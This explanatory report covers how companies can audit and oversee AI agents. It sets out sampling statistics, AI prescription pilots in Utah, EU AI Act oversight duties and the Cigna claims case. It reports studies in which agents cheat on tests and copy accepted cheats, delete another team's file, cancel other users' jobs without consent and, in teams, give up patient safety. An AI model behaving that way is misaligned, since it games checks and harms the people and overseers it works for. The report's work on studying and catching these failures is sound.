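If an auditor with Ines's rates from the first section (80% and 5%) flagged 65 actions in a sample of 1,000, the uncorrected estimate would be 6.5%. The corrected estimate would be (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%, which is the true rate in that example.

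When errors are rare, the corrected error rate is sensitive to the auditor's false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were 6%, the same 65 flags would mean an error rate of 0.7%. A better approach is to have a second person carefully check the 65 flagged actions, which is much less work than rechecking all 1,000. If that person correctly confirms 16 errors, the company can ignore false alarms and divide the confirmed 1.6% by the 80% catch rate to get an error rate of 2%.

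Rechecking only the flagged actions can't reveal errors that the first reviewer missed. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check each successful case of cheating that its software found in AI models' test records, but warns that the software may have missed others. The UK's AI Security Institute tested its automated monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how many cases it misses, and still treats its results as lower bounds.

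The undercount can be large. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited each of 1,518 records of AI models attempting cybersecurity tasks. When the models weren't instructed not to cheat, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Earlier audits of a similar set of tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of all records and 3.4% of successful ones. Kouremetis tested different models, and the 0.3% figure includes unsuccessful attempts, so missed cases explain only part of the gap. Even so, a company should be suspicious of a very low error rate from a quick audit.

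Missed errors also weaken a clean result. The upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × catch rate), so reviewers who catch 54% of errors, as people did in the study of a web-browsing agent, need about 5,600 clean draws to match 3,000 perfect ones. At that study's pace of nearly four minutes per check, the audit would take 370 hours instead of 100. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would need 22,000 draws. (A later section covers how a company can measure the catch rate.)

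### Checking risky actions more often

Reviewers who check a plain random sample spend most of their time on the actions agents take most often. Suppose the 285,000 unapproved actions include 20,000 replies to clients and 5,000 small refunds, and the rest are internal changes such as calendar entries and tickets. The table compares a plain sample of 3,000 with a stratified sample, which takes a set number of actions from each group.

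| | Actions per day | Draws in a plain sample | Upper limit if clean | Draws in a stratified sample | Upper limit if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal changes | 260,000 | 2,737 | 0.11% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Replies to clients | 20,000 | 210 | 1.4% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Small refunds | 5,000 | 53 | 5.5% | 1,000 | 0.3% |

With the plain sample, one refund in 20 could be wrong and the company could easily miss it. With the stratified sample, which takes the same 100 hours, the company learns much more about refunds and replies but less about calendar entries.

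The company then has to weight the results by the size of each group. If reviewers find 2 errors among the internal changes, 10 among the replies and 30 among the refunds, the sample's raw error rate is 42 out of 3,000, or 1.4%. But the full groups would contain about 520, 200 and 150 errors, a total of 870 out of 285,000, or 0.3%. A manager who saw only the raw rate would overestimate the agents' error rate by a factor of more than four.

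Risk-weighted sampling goes further by giving each action its own chance of selection. A $1,000 refund could be ten times as likely to enter the sample as a $100 one. Accountants do something similar with invoices, and ISA 530 describes both grouping by value and selection weighted by value. The software that scores the risk may wrongly rate an action as safe, so every action should keep some chance of selection. If an automated check decides which actions go ahead, the sample should also include actions it allowed with high confidence, because its undetected mistakes will be among them.

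### Releasing work in batches

Sampling can also prevent some harm if the agents' work can wait. For example, if the agents prepare updates to customer records overnight, the company could hold them until morning, check a sample and release the batch only if few of the sampled updates are wrong. Manufacturers call this acceptance sampling.

If reviewers check 300 updates and release the batch only when all 300 are right, a batch with 1% errors has a 5% chance of passing. But this rule also stops 26% of batches with only 0.1% errors. Reviewers could instead check 775 updates and allow up to three errors. That would still stop 95% of batches with 1% errors and would pass 99% of those with 0.1%, but it takes 26 hours of review per batch instead of 10.

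The amount of checking can depend on recent results. Under ISO 2859-1, the international standard for this kind of inspection, an inspector switches to a stricter plan if two out of five consecutive batches fail, and returns to the normal plan after five consecutive batches pass. A company could adopt the same rule for its agents' record updates, but not for Ines's overnight replies, because her client in Hong Kong would be waiting for the batch.

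### Errors that come in clusters

When reviewers pick every action at random from the whole company's log, the formula works even if many agents make the same mistake. The randomness comes from the picking, not from the agents. But reviewers may prefer to pick 300 agents and read ten actions by each, since they then have to learn about fewer employees' work. An agent that misreads one client's date format will probably misread it again, so ten actions by one agent reveal less than ten by different agents. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

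design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of actions per agent, and r is the correlation between errors in the same agent's actions. r is 0 if one error doesn't make the agent's next action more likely to be wrong, and 1 if an agent's actions are either all right or all wrong. With ten actions per agent and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 3,000 draws then provide only as much information as 3,000 ÷ 2.8, or about 1,070, independent ones. If the audit finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1 in 360.

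Reading in clusters can still save time. Suppose an agent's first action takes two minutes to check and each later one takes a minute, because the reviewer already knows the context. The 3,000 draws then take 55 hours. With a correlation of 0.2, they give no more information than 36 hours of independent draws, so clustering wastes time. With a correlation of 0.05, they give the same information as 69 hours of independent draws, so clustering saves time. A company can estimate the correlation from its first few audits.

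A thousand agents that run on one model tend to have the same weaknesses, so their error rates can all jump at once when the supplier updates the model. If an update arrives overnight, a random sample of Monday's actions is a poor guide to Tuesday's, even if it was accurate for Monday.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code that cheated the test.

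When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier work, in which code that passed the tests was labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An audit in the first of those rounds would have badly underestimated how common cheating was by the last.

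The same clustering can help an auditor who has found one bad action find others. In a network like Vaid's, an auditor would find another cheat nearly half the time by checking agents with a cheating neighbor, and one time in 50 by checking the others. A company could follow up every serious error by checking the agents that read or reused the work. It should leave errors found this way out of its estimate of the error rate, because these checks are not random.

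Finding a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better when nobody had accepted the cheat. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

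So after a bad audit result, a company should probably remove the bad work from any record that agents share, rather than just mark it as wrong. It may also need to restart agents that have seen the work. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over from one that had seen an accepted cheat, with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%.

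These experiments show what can happen, but they don't predict what will happen in offices. All the tasks involved programming with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But office agents read each other's work. If Ines's agent closes a ticket without solving the problem and the ticketing system accepts it, her colleagues' agents may find that ticket when they look for examples.

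### How much error rates vary between models

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had freed the space would have approved its work.

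The table's results for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column gives the sampling formula's result for each rate.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Runs to check for a 95% chance of finding a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 271 |
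| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and models from the same developer differ widely. A company shouldn't use these figures as its own base rates, since Gray Swan chose the scenarios to test for cheating and a run can contain many actions. A model's rate also depends on the situation. Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments but cheated in about one run in 25 in Gray Swan's scenarios.

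But the table is a good reason to start the audit over whenever the agents change models. If a company has checked 3,000 of one model's actions without finding an error and then switches to a cheaper model, the old sample may be almost useless. The company could check 300 actions on the first day, which would take ten hours and have at least a 95% chance of catching an error if 1% or more of the actions were wrong. If the results were good, it could then go back to 150 a day.

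### From approving every case to a weekly sample

Utah is testing a gradual move from approval to sampling with real patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes topical acne treatments. In the first stage, limited to 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians review a sample once a week. The pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

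If each patient gets one prescription and physicians check them all, finding no errors in the first stage would show that the error rate is probably below 3%. Finding none in the second stage either would lower that limit to 0.5%, based on the 600 patients from both stages. Weekly samples of 20 would then have to be free of errors for 15 weeks to show, on their own, that the rate is probably below 1%.

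The stages will probably include some disagreements. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases, so three or four disagreements per 100 patients would be no surprise. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, because doctors also disagree with each other. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician to review the AI's decisions agreed with 91% of them, and that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The apparent error rate is therefore 9% with one reviewer and 3% with two. Counting only disagreements that could have harmed the patient would be a more useful way to decide whether to move to the next stage.

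Physicians can also agree with the AI too often because of automation bias. To get stronger evidence, the company could have them choose a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's choice.

What a clean sample shows also depends on whether a pilot counts cases across all drugs or within each class. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician checks renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* adds that physicians will review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. But the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, with about 10% of prescriptions sampled after that.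 If all 250 were clean, the limit on the error rate would be 1.2% either way, but it would apply to all the drugs together in the first version and to each class separately in the second. Since the pilot covers 191 drugs, 250 patients in total would provide an average of little more than one case per drug, and the AI could be consistently wrong about a rarely prescribed one without the check revealing it.

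### What evidence should permit each step

The number of patients is therefore a poor criterion by itself. A company that wants to stop requiring approval for some kind of action should first decide what error rate it can accept. It could use 2.5%, because approval in the previous section's example was worthwhile only when the chance of harm was higher than that. The table shows how many careful checks it takes to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.5% or a stricter limit.

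| Harmful actions found | Checks to show a rate below 2.5% | Checks to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 300 |
| 1 | 190 | 470 |
| 2 | 250 | 630 |
| 3 | 310 | 775 |

By this standard, 100 clean cases are not quite enough to stop requiring approval. The company should also choose the number of checks in advance, because if it keeps checking until the result looks good enough, it is more likely to reach that result by luck.

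Replacing approval with later review also requires that a day's delay do little harm. A physician who disagrees with a prescription for acne cream can contact the patient the next day, but next-day review of emails can't replace approval if a single bad email would do serious harm.

Before moving from checking every case to checking a sample, a company needs to know that the error rate is steady as well as low. It should have results from every important kind of case and from more than one week, since a fault may affect only month-end payments. It also has to accept that new faults will take longer to find. With 10% of cases in the sample, the AI would make ten errors on average before reviewers saw one, and reviewers would have about a 5% chance of missing the first 28.

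Doctronic's agreement also requires the company to report monthly how often physicians agreed with the AI, with separate figures for the renewals the AI accepted and those it denied. A company with shadow agents could similarly sample the actions its automated check blocked, to find out how much harmless work the check is stopping. Doctronic must also send the state excerpts from a random sample of its successful and unsuccessful cases. For Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) provides for state-vetted outside auditors to receive data for statistical validation. Without some outside check, a company that benefits from moving to the next stage would be the only judge of whether it was ready.

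Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026, despite these safeguards, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began, so when the board objected, physicians were reviewing each renewal before it went out.

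A company also needs rules for when to return to approving every action of a certain kind. It could do so after a new model, a change in what the agent may do, or two bad samples out of five. For an office, the hardest part may be getting enough cases of each kind. Nolla's AI chooses from a short list of approved treatments, so 100 patients provide 100 fairly similar decisions. Ines approves 15 actions a day, and perhaps three are changes to customer records, so she would need 40 working days to collect 120 such changes. Her company could collect 120 in an hour by combining the results from all its employees, but that would show only that the agents are reliable on average, not that hers is.

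## Deciding who reviews and who answers for errors

The company has to decide who does the approvals and audits, and who answers to the client when an error gets through. Ines could do both for her own agent, her manager could do both for the team's agents, or a separate team could do both for all the company's agents. The company could also give the two jobs to different people, since checking an action requires understanding it, while answering for it requires the power to put it right.

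### Three ways to assign the reviews

In the company with 1,000 employees, each agent makes 15 approval requests a day, and each takes two minutes to review.

| | Paired employee | Manager of ten pairs | Separate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the work | Knows the clients and their history | Knows the kind of work, but fewer of the clients | Knows the rules and the agents' common faults |
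| Time needed per day | 30 minutes each | 5 hours each | 500 hours in total |
| Interest in the outcome | Gains from the agent's speed | Gains from the team's output | Gains nothing from speed and loses nothing from delay |
| View of the whole | One agent | Ten agents | Every agent |

The separate team would need about 80 full-time reviewers if they were busy 80% of the time. That estimate is optimistic, because a stranger would have to look up things Ines already knows. If looking things up raised the average review time from two minutes to five, the team would need nearly 200 people.

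Ines knows the work best, but her own interests can bias her review. If her agent offers a client a discount that wins a renewal and raises her bonus, she has a reason to approve it. Her manager may share that interest, since the renewal also counts toward the team's results. A separate team has no stake in the renewal, but it may be too strict if the company blames it for every harmful action it misses and never for holding up harmless ones.

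Combining these options would probably work better than using any one alone, although nobody seems to have tested them against each other. Ines could approve ordinary actions, with a named colleague covering her vacations. Her manager could approve any action in which she has a personal stake. The separate team could audit 150 actions a day and maintain the rules for the automated check, and it would need only a few people instead of 80.

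### A named owner at BNY

Ferrazzi and Smith quote BNY's chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, as saying that the bank monitors its digital employees continuously "while accountability always remains with our people". Rachel Lewis supervises nine of these digital employees and thousands of staff, so she can't be reading everything the digital employees do. She can still own them in the sense that Hala Jalwan, whose company Rivio.ai builds purchasing agents, describes to Ferrazzi and Smith. Jalwan says an owner sets the objective, defines the limits, decides when the agent should escalate and remains accountable for the result. Unlike reviewing, these tasks don't grow much as the number of actions increases.

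Russell's statement is a principle, and what happens to a supervisor after a costly mistake would be better evidence of how it works. The principle is easier to apply to a digital employee, which has its own login, than to a shadow agent. Because Ines's agent uses her account, she appears responsible for everything it does, including the results of settings she can't change. Her company could avoid this by recording who is responsible for each part: Ines for the instructions she gives, her manager for the kinds of work the agent may do, and the head of the separate team for what the automated check allows.

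Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* recommends giving every agent a named manager who is responsible for its output. It bases this advice on the BCG experiment, in which only a minority of managers checked an "AI employee" less carefully, so the advice needs other support. Experiments on teams of AI agents provide some support.

### When nobody owns the safety of the whole

People in a group often do less about a problem than they would alone, because somebody else could deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s, when experiments showed that bystanders were slower to help in an emergency if others were present.

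In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in agents. They had either one agent or a team of nine write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager agent divided the program among eight coders. The two goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Treating only the 27 patients needed to reach the 95% target would bring the average for 100 patients to $1,445.

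The agents had to trade one goal against the other, and teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the team's software missed about 16 more sepsis patients out of 28 than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. With two of the weaker models, the gap was five points or less. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't tell from one agent's behavior how a team of the same agents will behave.

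An AI model then read the records of each run. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview's teams tested the complete program less often than the single agent did, found harm less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried several changes to the team. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, and how much of it remains after allowing for those three behaviors.

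| | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears, so the three behaviors probably account for most of it. The safety lead seems to work the same way, by making sure somebody tests and fixes the whole program. The document seems to make each agent more cautious about its own part. The evidence has weaknesses, since the model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, and the same behaviors explained much less of the gap in the news task.

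Review by other agents did not reliably help in either task. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and a project manager who reviewed everyone. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program. In the sepsis task, it was not enough to make every coder responsible for the whole program and tell them all to fix any problem they saw. The safety lead had similar powers, but there was only one.

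In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The researchers gave one agent authority over the team's ethics and placed it outside the normal chain of command. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams had scored clearly lower on ethics than single agents, and this change raised the team's score above the single agent's.

All the models came from Anthropic, and the reviewers were agents, so human reviewers might do better. But a company that tells 1,000 employees to watch over the whole system shouldn't expect the same result as one that gives a single person that job and the power to act. If that person is Ines's manager, that power should cover other teams' agents, because the fault may start with them.

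### When everyone has their own agent

The agents in those teams shared a goal, but shadow agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group of users with a separate agent for each user. In 77 scenarios, the users had to share something that could not satisfy them all. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

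| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for AI computing | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for releasing code | Value of released work, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

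In a fourth setting, users shared a group order or booking, and one of them made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent fulfilled the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

The groups failed in different ways. In the computing scenarios, many agents did nothing, especially in large groups. In groups of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5's agents missed some cases, but in 80% of those at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

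Messaging did not solve the problem. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, groups without messaging did at least as well as groups with it for four of the five models. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was often missing from that agent's working context when it checked out.

Agents also interfered with each other. In the computing scenarios, agents running on GPT and Qwen models canceled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually finished more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so a manager who looked only at the total would usually prefer the runs in which users' jobs were canceled or cut back without their consent.

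A company can avoid these losses without taking away everyone's agent. In the computing scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Groups of four and eight then did better than the single agent, though groups of sixteen did not. In the clinic, firmer instructions on booking raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, which was also above the single agent's rate.

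Letting only a lead check out didn't help with the group orders. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 47% succeeded under this rule, compared with 46% with no change. When they instead blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. A company therefore has to find out why its agents are failing before it chooses a remedy.

### What a firm-wide reviewer needs to see

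If every employee checks only their own agent, decisions that are right individually can still harm the company together. Suppose that after a service failure, 40 account managers' agents each propose a $200 refund to a client. Each refund is within the limit and seems fair, so every manager approves. Together the refunds cost $8,000, which exceeds the month's budget of $5,000.

Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of nine agents had to place a job with one of two services, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. In all 24 groups that saw a record of an earlier success, every agent chose the same service, so six jobs went through, three failed, and the other service went unused. A reviewer who checked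 only one agent would have found its choice sensible.

A firm-wide reviewer can catch such problems, but reading more of the same approval requests won't help. The table lists what would reveal each kind of failure.

| Failure | What the paired employee sees | What a firm-wide reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents overspend a shared budget | One reasonable expense | Running totals for the budget |
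| Agents put minor work before urgent work | Their own work in progress | The company's priorities and everyone's queue |
| One agent cancels another's job | Their own job finishing early | Both agents' records, in order of time |
| All the agents choose the same option | A sensible choice | How much of every option is in use |
| No agent deals with an urgent request | Nothing | A list of requests that are still open |
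| An agent acts before reading a message | A completed task | When the message arrived and when the agent read it |

Open requests are the easiest to overlook, because approval queues and audit samples contain only what agents did or proposed. A patient whom nobody booked would appear in neither. The reviewer has to start from what clients and colleagues asked for and check what happened to each request.

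The reviewer also needs the authority to pause agents in several departments at once. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can act on a whole system of agents when it governs all of them, but not when its agents deal with those of other companies. If a client's agent and Ines's agent keep answering each other all night, her firm can see and stop only its own side.

### Which uses at work the EU's AI Act covers

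The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, high-risk workplace uses include recruiting people, deciding on their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to their behavior or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating their performance. Other high-risk uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, affect clients.

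Most of what Ines's agent does is therefore outside these rules. The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples of which systems are high-risk. One that assigns a law firm's cases by how quickly associates answer email is high-risk, but one that suggests flights for a business trip isn't. A system that only schedules job interviews qualifies for an exemption. Passing tickets to the right department is probably fine too, but a system designed to pass them to whichever colleague has worked fastest could be high-risk.

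The company's oversight could also fall under the Act if the separate team used AI to score how well each employee reviews an agent's work, because that system would be evaluating workers' performance.

A company can't avoid the rules for high-risk AI by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting a hiring decision among five agents wouldn't avoid the rules either.

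### Time, competence and authority

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act sets out how providers must design a system so that people can oversee it, and *Article 26* covers oversight by the organizations that use the system.

| | Article 14 (design) | Article 26 (use) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Overseers must have the necessary competence and training |
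| Authority | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system | Overseers must have the necessary authority |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though they must have "the necessary support" |

The duties don't explicitly require employers to give reviewers enough time. An employer could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority, then allow two hours for five hours of reviews. "Necessary support" could well include enough time, and people can hardly oversee a system "effectively", as Article 14 requires, if they can't keep up with it. But Article 26 also leaves employers free to organize their own resources, and no court has ruled on the question under these duties because they don't apply yet.

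The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses described here, and until August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Agents change often, so this exception may not last long for them. The amendments did not change the wording on competence, training, authority and support, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms.

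The amended Act also has a weaker duty that covers ordinary agents like Ines's. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the amendment, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

Even full compliance would not guarantee good reviews. Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice despite their training. Many companies may not even comply. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams point to an organizational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26. A chart can show who the reviewer is, but not whether that person has ever stopped anything or had time to try.

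Singapore's guidance covers agents in general, including those that update customer records or make payments, so it applies to far more of what Ines's agent does. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends dividing responsibilities clearly, requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and training employees to oversee agents. It also recommends regularly auditing the human oversight, including how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond.

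Those response times could show that a reviewer has too little time, a problem the EU's articles don't directly address. But Singapore's framework is voluntary. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a guide to best practice.

### Who takes the blame

A named reviewer can make a company look more in control than it is. Madeleine Clare Elish, who has studied accidents involving automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a reviewer who takes the blame similarly protects the company and the AI's supplier.

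Ines could easily end up in this position. She didn't choose the model, set the escalation rate or decide how much time she has for reviews. In the earlier example, the company's 1,000 employees catch 80% of the harmful actions they review and approve the other 20%, or 5.4 a day. Over 250 working days, they approve about 1,350, more than one per employee. If these are spread randomly among them, about three quarters of the staff will approve at least one harmful action in a year, even though all of them review well. The company accepted this error rate when it designed the process, so it makes little sense to treat each case as a personal failure.

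The Commission gives an example of nominal oversight. It describes a ride-hailing platform where people formally oversee drivers' pay, but in practice the algorithm sets it and appeals rarely change anything.

But removing the name would leave the driver worse off. Someone who loses money to an agent's mistake needs a person who can find out what happened, reverse the mistake and arrange compensation. If nobody has that job, the employee can blame the agent, the manager the employee, and the company its supplier. IMDA warns that accountability becomes diffuse when several parties share responsibility for an agent. The experiments with safety leads suggest that naming one owner can also prevent harm.

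Both arguments are right if the person who answers to the client, the owner, can be someone other than the person who clicked "approve". The owner should be someone who can pause the agent, change its permissions and authorize a refund. For a payment sent to the wrong account, that might be the head of payments. The owner would need a record of what the agent did, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. Article 26 requires companies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but those logs may not record what was on the reviewer's screen.

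Reviewers should still answer for some errors, or they would have less reason to be careful. Ines would be at fault if she told the agent to skip a check, or if she approved a change of bank details without reading it when she had ten free minutes. If she had 150 requests that day, her manager should explain why she was given so many. If the automated check never sent her the payment, the team that set the check's rules should explain why.

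## Testing whether the reviewers still catch errors

To find out how well its reviewers catch errors, a company has to give them some requests that it already knows are wrong. Its records can show that employees completed every review on time and that Ines clicked "approve" 15 times on Tuesday, but not whether any of those 15 actions was harmful.

### What ordinary records can show

Approval software can record how often people approve, how long they take, what they write and how many requests are waiting. Any of these can change for a bad reason or a harmless one.

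| Signal | Bad reason | Harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| More approvals | Reviewers check less | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| Fewer seconds per review | Reviewers skim | Requests are shorter or more familiar |
| Fewer comments | Reviewers have stopped reading | There is less to correct |
| Long runs of approvals | Reviewers approve everything | Errors are rare |
| No backlog | Reviewers rush to clear it | Reviewers have enough time |

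Yu and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two kinds of reason when they studied reviews on GitHub.

Review time is the most useful of these signals, but it can only show that a reviewer didn't read everything. A 150-word email takes about 38 seconds to read at 238 words a minute, so if Ines approves one after five seconds, she hasn't read it all. If she takes five minutes, she may have read it carefully or been away from her desk.

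Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that stay the same when the agent's work gets more complex, and tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake. Ines's company, for example, could record whether she opens the contract before she approves a refund. Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested these proposals, which are their own, and they warn that any such measure loses its value once people try to improve their score. If the company rewarded employees for opening contracts, some would open them without reading them.

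### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna had doctors sign off on claim denials and kept detailed records of how many each doctor handled. In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each claim.

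Cigna used software called PxDx to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which it would pay for the test or treatment. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 in ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard that counted the PxDx cases they had cleared but didn't measure their accuracy.

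Appeals give some idea of accuracy, but not a reliable one. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that customers won about 80% of their appeals. But an internal document that ProPublica obtained estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If both figures applied to these claims, appeals would have reversed 4% of the denials and left 95% unexamined. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% can't be applied to denials that weren't appealed. A second internal review can also miss an error. When one patient appealed over a $350 blood test, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial before an outside reviewer overturned it.

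Cigna (2023) responded in July that the media had misrepresented PxDx. In a longer statement, Cigna described it as simple code-matching, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the software automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, that patients had already received their treatment, and that doctors had no incentive to deny claims. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports Cigna's account that the other claims went to a physician for individual review, at most 50 at a time.

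A doctor may well be able to confirm in one second that two codes don't match. But a doctor who does nothing more is only signing off on the software's decision.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the wording of insurance plans that promised a decision by a medical director. The court allowed a claim for breach of duty to proceed but dismissed others, and it found that three of the six patients' insurance claims had not gone through PxDx. At that stage a court assumes most of the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

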